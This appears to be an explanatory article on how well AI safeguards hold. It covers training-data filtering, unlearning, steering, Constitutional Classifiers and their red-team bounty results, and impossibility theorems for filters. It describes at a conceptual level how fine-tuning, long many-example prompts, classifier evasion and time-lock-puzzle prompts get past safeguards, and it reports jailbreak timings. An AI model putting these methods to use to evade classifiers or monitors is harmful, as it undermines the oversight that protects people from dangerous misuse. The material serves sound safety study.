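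The filtered models were tested for the missing knowledge with questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. When the questions had no answer options, the models scored at chance, even with 16 solved questions in the prompt. Multiple-choice results were less clear, perhaps because a model can often guess the answer from the options. On the original version of the multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

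The best test of whether a safeguard removes knowledge is to change the weights again and see whether the knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues report that models pretrained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology texts. Existing safeguards added after pretraining, they report, consistently fail within several hundred steps.

Circuit breaking is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. In ordinary tests, it performed about as well as filtering. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models did not. The Wikipedia text can't have taught them the biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the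 weights of the models with circuit breaking.

This also applies to unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge after training. Schwarzschild and colleagues used prompts to recover a considerable share of the answers that models were supposed to have forgotten. O'Brien and colleagues describe current unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. Arora and colleagues show with small models that fine-tuning can erase knowledge in principle, but a refusal or a low test score is poor evidence that it has done so.

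A model that lacks knowledge can still use it if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to answer a question from a text.

In this case the prompt provides the dangerous content, much as it does when a model copies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model. The risk is greater when the model can use a search tool to find material the user would not have found, or can combine scattered facts.

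Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied summaries and more resistant to prompts with solved questions. But no model the researchers tested, including this one, withstood being fine-tuned on the biology texts and then given the summary in the prompt.

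## What the result means for safeguards

If fine-tuning is a model's only safeguard, and the undesired behaviour survives as a component of the kind Wolf and colleagues describe, the developer can't truthfully claim that no prompt will elicit the behaviour. More fine-tuning doesn't change this unless it reduces the starting weight α to zero or alters the component so much that the theorem's premises no longer hold.

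If its premises hold, the theorem guarantees that a prompt eliciting the behaviour exists. It doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, and it doesn't cover systems with other defences around the model.

### From a prompt that exists to a safeguard that fails

The conclusion that a safeguard fails because such a prompt exists depends on five premises:

1. The behaviour forms a component that meets the theorem's conditions.
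2. At least one working prompt fits within the length that the system accepts.
3. Someone who wants the behaviour can find such a prompt at a cost they are willing to pay.
4. The prompt reaches the model, and the reply reaches the user.
5. The reply causes the harm that the developer wanted to prevent.

The theorem assumes the first premise. It helps with the second by giving a sufficient prompt length, which was only one to seven sentences for the Llama 2 values. But the prompts that made Claude 2.0 answer harmful requests were tens of thousands of tokens long, too long for older context windows.

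Prompt length is a poor guide to the effort in the third premise. In the original worked example, making the ill-behaved source a million times rarer adds three bad sentences to the prompt. Someone who can easily write such sentences needs perhaps another minute. But if the user has to guess each sentence from a million candidates, and learns only whether the complete prompt worked, the user needs up to 10<sup>18</sup> times as many guesses. Under the proof, the user's task is closer to writing than to guessing, because ordinary text from the ill-behaved source is enough. The Llama 2 experiments supported this for mild attitudes such as disagreeableness. For behaviours that developers suppress much harder, the effort can be determined only by measuring it.

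The fourth premise is automatically true if fine-tuning is the only safeguard, because nothing else checks the request or the reply.

The fifth depends on the harm. An insult does its damage as soon as the user reads it, but someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions and can't check them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a subject. A safeguard that lets through an occasional bad reply has failed to prevent insults but may still stop someone from making a weapon.

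### Insufficient protection or a higher cost

Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it is "not safe against adversarial prompting attacks". On this reading, fine-tuning is inherently insufficient, because safety has to hold for every prompt a user might choose. This reading is most convincing when a single success would do great damage or many people will try to find a working prompt. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%.

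You can also see fine-tuning as one layer of protection that makes misuse harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, takes this view of safeguards in general in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that they can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. This delay, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", gives society time to prepare.

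For safeguards, whether a working prompt exists matters less than how hard it is to find and how long it keeps working. Someone who finds a prompt can publish it, and everyone else can then use it without having to search for it. The difficulty of finding a prompt therefore gives lasting protection only if the developer can notice the prompt and block it.

Even on this second reading, the logarithm in the theorem is a reason not to rely on fine-tuning alone. Because of it, training that only lowers α adds little work for users who can easily write text typical of the undesired component. Fine-tuning adds much more work if such text is hard to write, or if training changes more than α, as the deeper fine-tuning described earlier appears to do.

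### A limit on prompt length

A cap on prompt length works only if the shortest successful prompt is longer than the cap. The theorem doesn't give that minimum length, so a developer can't use it to choose a safe cap.

In the tests on Claude 2.0, a prompt limit of 4,096 tokens would have left room for about 12 of the harmful examples that Anil and colleagues used, too few for that attack to succeed often. The limit would not have stopped attacks that elicited insults, which needed only about eight examples, or the three-sentence prompts that worked on Llama 2.

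A cap is more useful when combined with a limit on attempts. In the earlier example, α is one in a trillion and the ill-behaved source always shows the behaviour. If the cap allows three bad sentences and the deployer closes an account after 100 attempts, the user has a 0.007% chance of eliciting the behaviour. If the cap allows five, the chance is about 44%. The deployer would have to set the cap quite precisely, without knowing α or how much evidence a sentence can supply.

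The cap must also cover everything the model reads, including earlier turns and attached documents, because all of it can supply evidence. It therefore removes the long context that people need to analyse books or large programs.

### Changing the model's activations

Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling the model while it runs, though in their conference slides they write only that such methods "might remedy" the weakness. One such method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text). To find the vector, researchers run the model on pairs of good and bad texts and look for the direction in which its activations differ.

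Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse what this achieves and what it costs. Let $r$ be the strength of the steering and $B_0$ the model's average behaviour score after some prompt without steering. Every reply scores either +1 or −1. If the resulting change in the last layer separates good replies from bad ones, the average score with steering satisfies

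$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(a\,r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\big)$$

Here $a$ measures how well the vector separates the replies. For small $r$, the right-hand side rises roughly in proportion to $r$, and for large $r$ it levels off at +1.

The bound is easier to interpret in log-odds. When each reply scores either +1 or −1, $\operatorname{arctanh} B_0$ is half the log-odds of a good reply, so steering adds at least $2ar$ to those log-odds.

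Steering has a different effect from lowering α by the same amount. In the original worked example, a user can cancel a 5-unit reduction in the log-odds of the ill-behaved source by adding about one more bad sentence to the prompt. Steering that adds 5 units to the log-odds of a good sentence applies to every sentence the model writes. The ill-behaved source produces a good sentence 10% of the time, so even a very long bad prompt leaves a 10% chance of one. Steering raises that chance to at least 94%, however many bad sentences the prompt contains.

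The protection is much weaker if some prompt can make good replies extremely rare. If a prompt reduces their probability to 0.0001%, adding 5 units raises it only to about 0.015%. The theorem guarantees that some strength is enough for each prompt, but not that one strength is enough for all prompts.

Wolf and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible without altering the model while it is in use. But the timing can't matter, because steering the model by adding the same vector every time has the same effect as a permanent change. The steered model also has a fixed distribution over texts, and the 2023 theorem would apply to that distribution if it met the theorem's premises. Steering can help because it may break the premise that the ill-behaved component stays bad under every prompt.

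The cost is a loss of ability on unrelated questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $P_0$ before steering, the bound afterwards is

$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,t\,\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}c^2r^2\big)}$$

The number $c$ measures how much the vector disturbs the scores of possible answers, and $t$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how tight the bound is. (The paper uses other symbols, some of which have different meanings here.)

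The loss grows with the square of $r$ because the disturbance is random. It raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers those of others, but softmax uses exponentials, so the increases outweigh the decreases. For two equally likely wrong answers, shifts of +0.1 and −0.1 increase their combined weight by 0.5%. Doubling the shifts to +0.2 and −0.2 increases it by 2%, four times as much.

The table shows both bounds for a model that starts with an average behaviour score of −0.5 and a 60% chance of answering correctly, with $a = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $t = 1$.

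| Steering strength | Lowest average behaviour score | Highest chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 60% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 59% |
| 1 | +0.42 | 57% |
| 2.5 | +0.96 | 46% |
| 5 | above +0.99 | 27% |
| 10 | above +0.99 | 10% |

A little steering improves behaviour a great deal and barely reduces the model's ability. Making the steering strong adds almost no further improvement, and the model loses much of its ability. The bound on correct answers isn't certain for any single question, but with about ten likely tokens it holds with a probability of at least 80%.

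Experiments with Llama 2 13B and its chat version produced curves of this shape. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the average behaviour score on requests for harmful help and on racist statements. Scores on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks were highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. But these experiments used plain requests, not prompts written to defeat the steering. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which steering lowered the success rate of adversarial attacks from 50% to less than 15%, a large improvement, though attacks could still succeed.

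Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, but Wolf and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily disturb unrelated abilities the way steering does, so they expect it to preserve helpfulness better. The advantage of steering is that a developer can adjust its strength while the model is in use.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a request or a reply is harmful. The probability that a harmful reply reaches the user is then

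$$\Pr(\text{model writes it})\times\Pr(\text{classifiers miss it}\mid\text{model writes it})$$

A long prompt may bring the first factor close to one, but the classifiers can block the reply however likely the model was to produce it. Choosing the best of several replies is weaker in this respect because it always shows the user one of them. The classifiers' value now depends on how often they miss harmful replies when users look for their weaknesses, and on how many harmless requests they block.

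Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models fine-tuned for this task. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. They used a language model without safety training to generate example requests and replies for each topic, then trained the classifiers on these examples. The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold.

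To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

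The prototype refused requests much more often than later versions. A more practical version, which guarded against questions about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts that its developers had kept out of training. Without classifiers, the model refused 14%. This version refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

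Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people test systems that rarely refuse ordinary requests. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The amounts of computing in the table are relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
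|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Checking the request and the reply together helps because some replies look harmless on their own. The later systems save money by running a simple check on every exchange and examining only suspicious ones closely. In the final system, the simple check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model already computes. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores, which works better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

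People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic measured the refusal rate, about one request in 2,000, by recording the system's decisions on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without enforcing them.

The final system's lead in robustness is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If its true rate of vulnerabilities were the same as that of the separate classifiers, testers would still find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. If it were the same as the second system's, this would happen almost half the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust is stronger, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. This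 comparison is still rough, because the guarded models also changed, as did the questions and rewards in later tests.

A reward programme can also miss attacks. None of its participants found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Evading a classifier can also make a model's answers worse, which matters for the fifth premise. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method of evading the separate classifiers, and to 49% with another. Developers can't count on this loss, because it varied so much between the two methods and because Zhu and colleagues found that the more capable of two Claude models lost far less of its ability when jailbroken.

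### Theoretical limits on filters

Classifiers also have limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their main theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside it, but the filter doesn't, and the prompt looks innocent without the solution. The theorem relies on the unproven assumption that such puzzles exist.

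Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with malicious users using cryptographic keys. These theorems need weaker assumptions and also apply to filters with more computing time than the model. Another theorem extends the limits to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

Filters that check replies have more information, since they have access to what the model wrote, but Ball and colleagues prove that they can fail too. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm for which the second model's replies are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This is true even when the filter has more computing time than the model.

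The result for replies applies when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to save money. The result is less relevant to instructions for making a weapon, which an expert can usually recognise.

These theorems prove that such models exist, whereas Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to every model that meets its premises. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real losses, including a theft of over $60 million in 2016. The theorems rule out a general filtering method that works for any untrusted model, but leave open whether a particular classifier can protect the model it guards.

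The main theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this by arguing that a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. But a classifier for one dangerous subject doesn't need the model's other abilities, so even a slow one might not be able to replace the model.

Their conclusion concerns filters that have no access to the model's internals, but the probe in Anthropic's final system has that access. A model must decode hidden instructions before following them, and a probe could in principle detect the decoded instructions in the model's activations without repeating the decoding. The theorems don't rule this out, but they don't guarantee that a simple probe would detect the instructions.

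### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Most of the results on Anthropic's classifiers come from Anthropic. Evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which wrote in its 2025 report that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, and that the answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

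The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply in one area. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The comparison covers only two systems, and the institute's figures measure whether the model complied, not whether its answers would have helped a novice.

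Progress elsewhere was much slower. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably more robust. In a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the improvements mainly to companies' work on defences, including adding monitoring and fixing known weaknesses quickly.

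In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a universal jailbreak took six hours to develop. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the earlier figure for biology, but the two numbers don't show a trend because the subjects and systems differ.

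Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how much effort an attack takes. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, further attacks may mainly require computing time. Developers can automate their searches too. OpenAI says it spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 AI chip looking for universal jailbreaks while testing GPT-5.6.

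A company that runs its own model can use what such searches find to repair its defences. If a model's weights are public, anyone can switch off the classifiers or cheaply remove the refusals by further training, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. An attacker may then not need to find a prompt, so the developer has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on the model refusing, such as filtering the training data.
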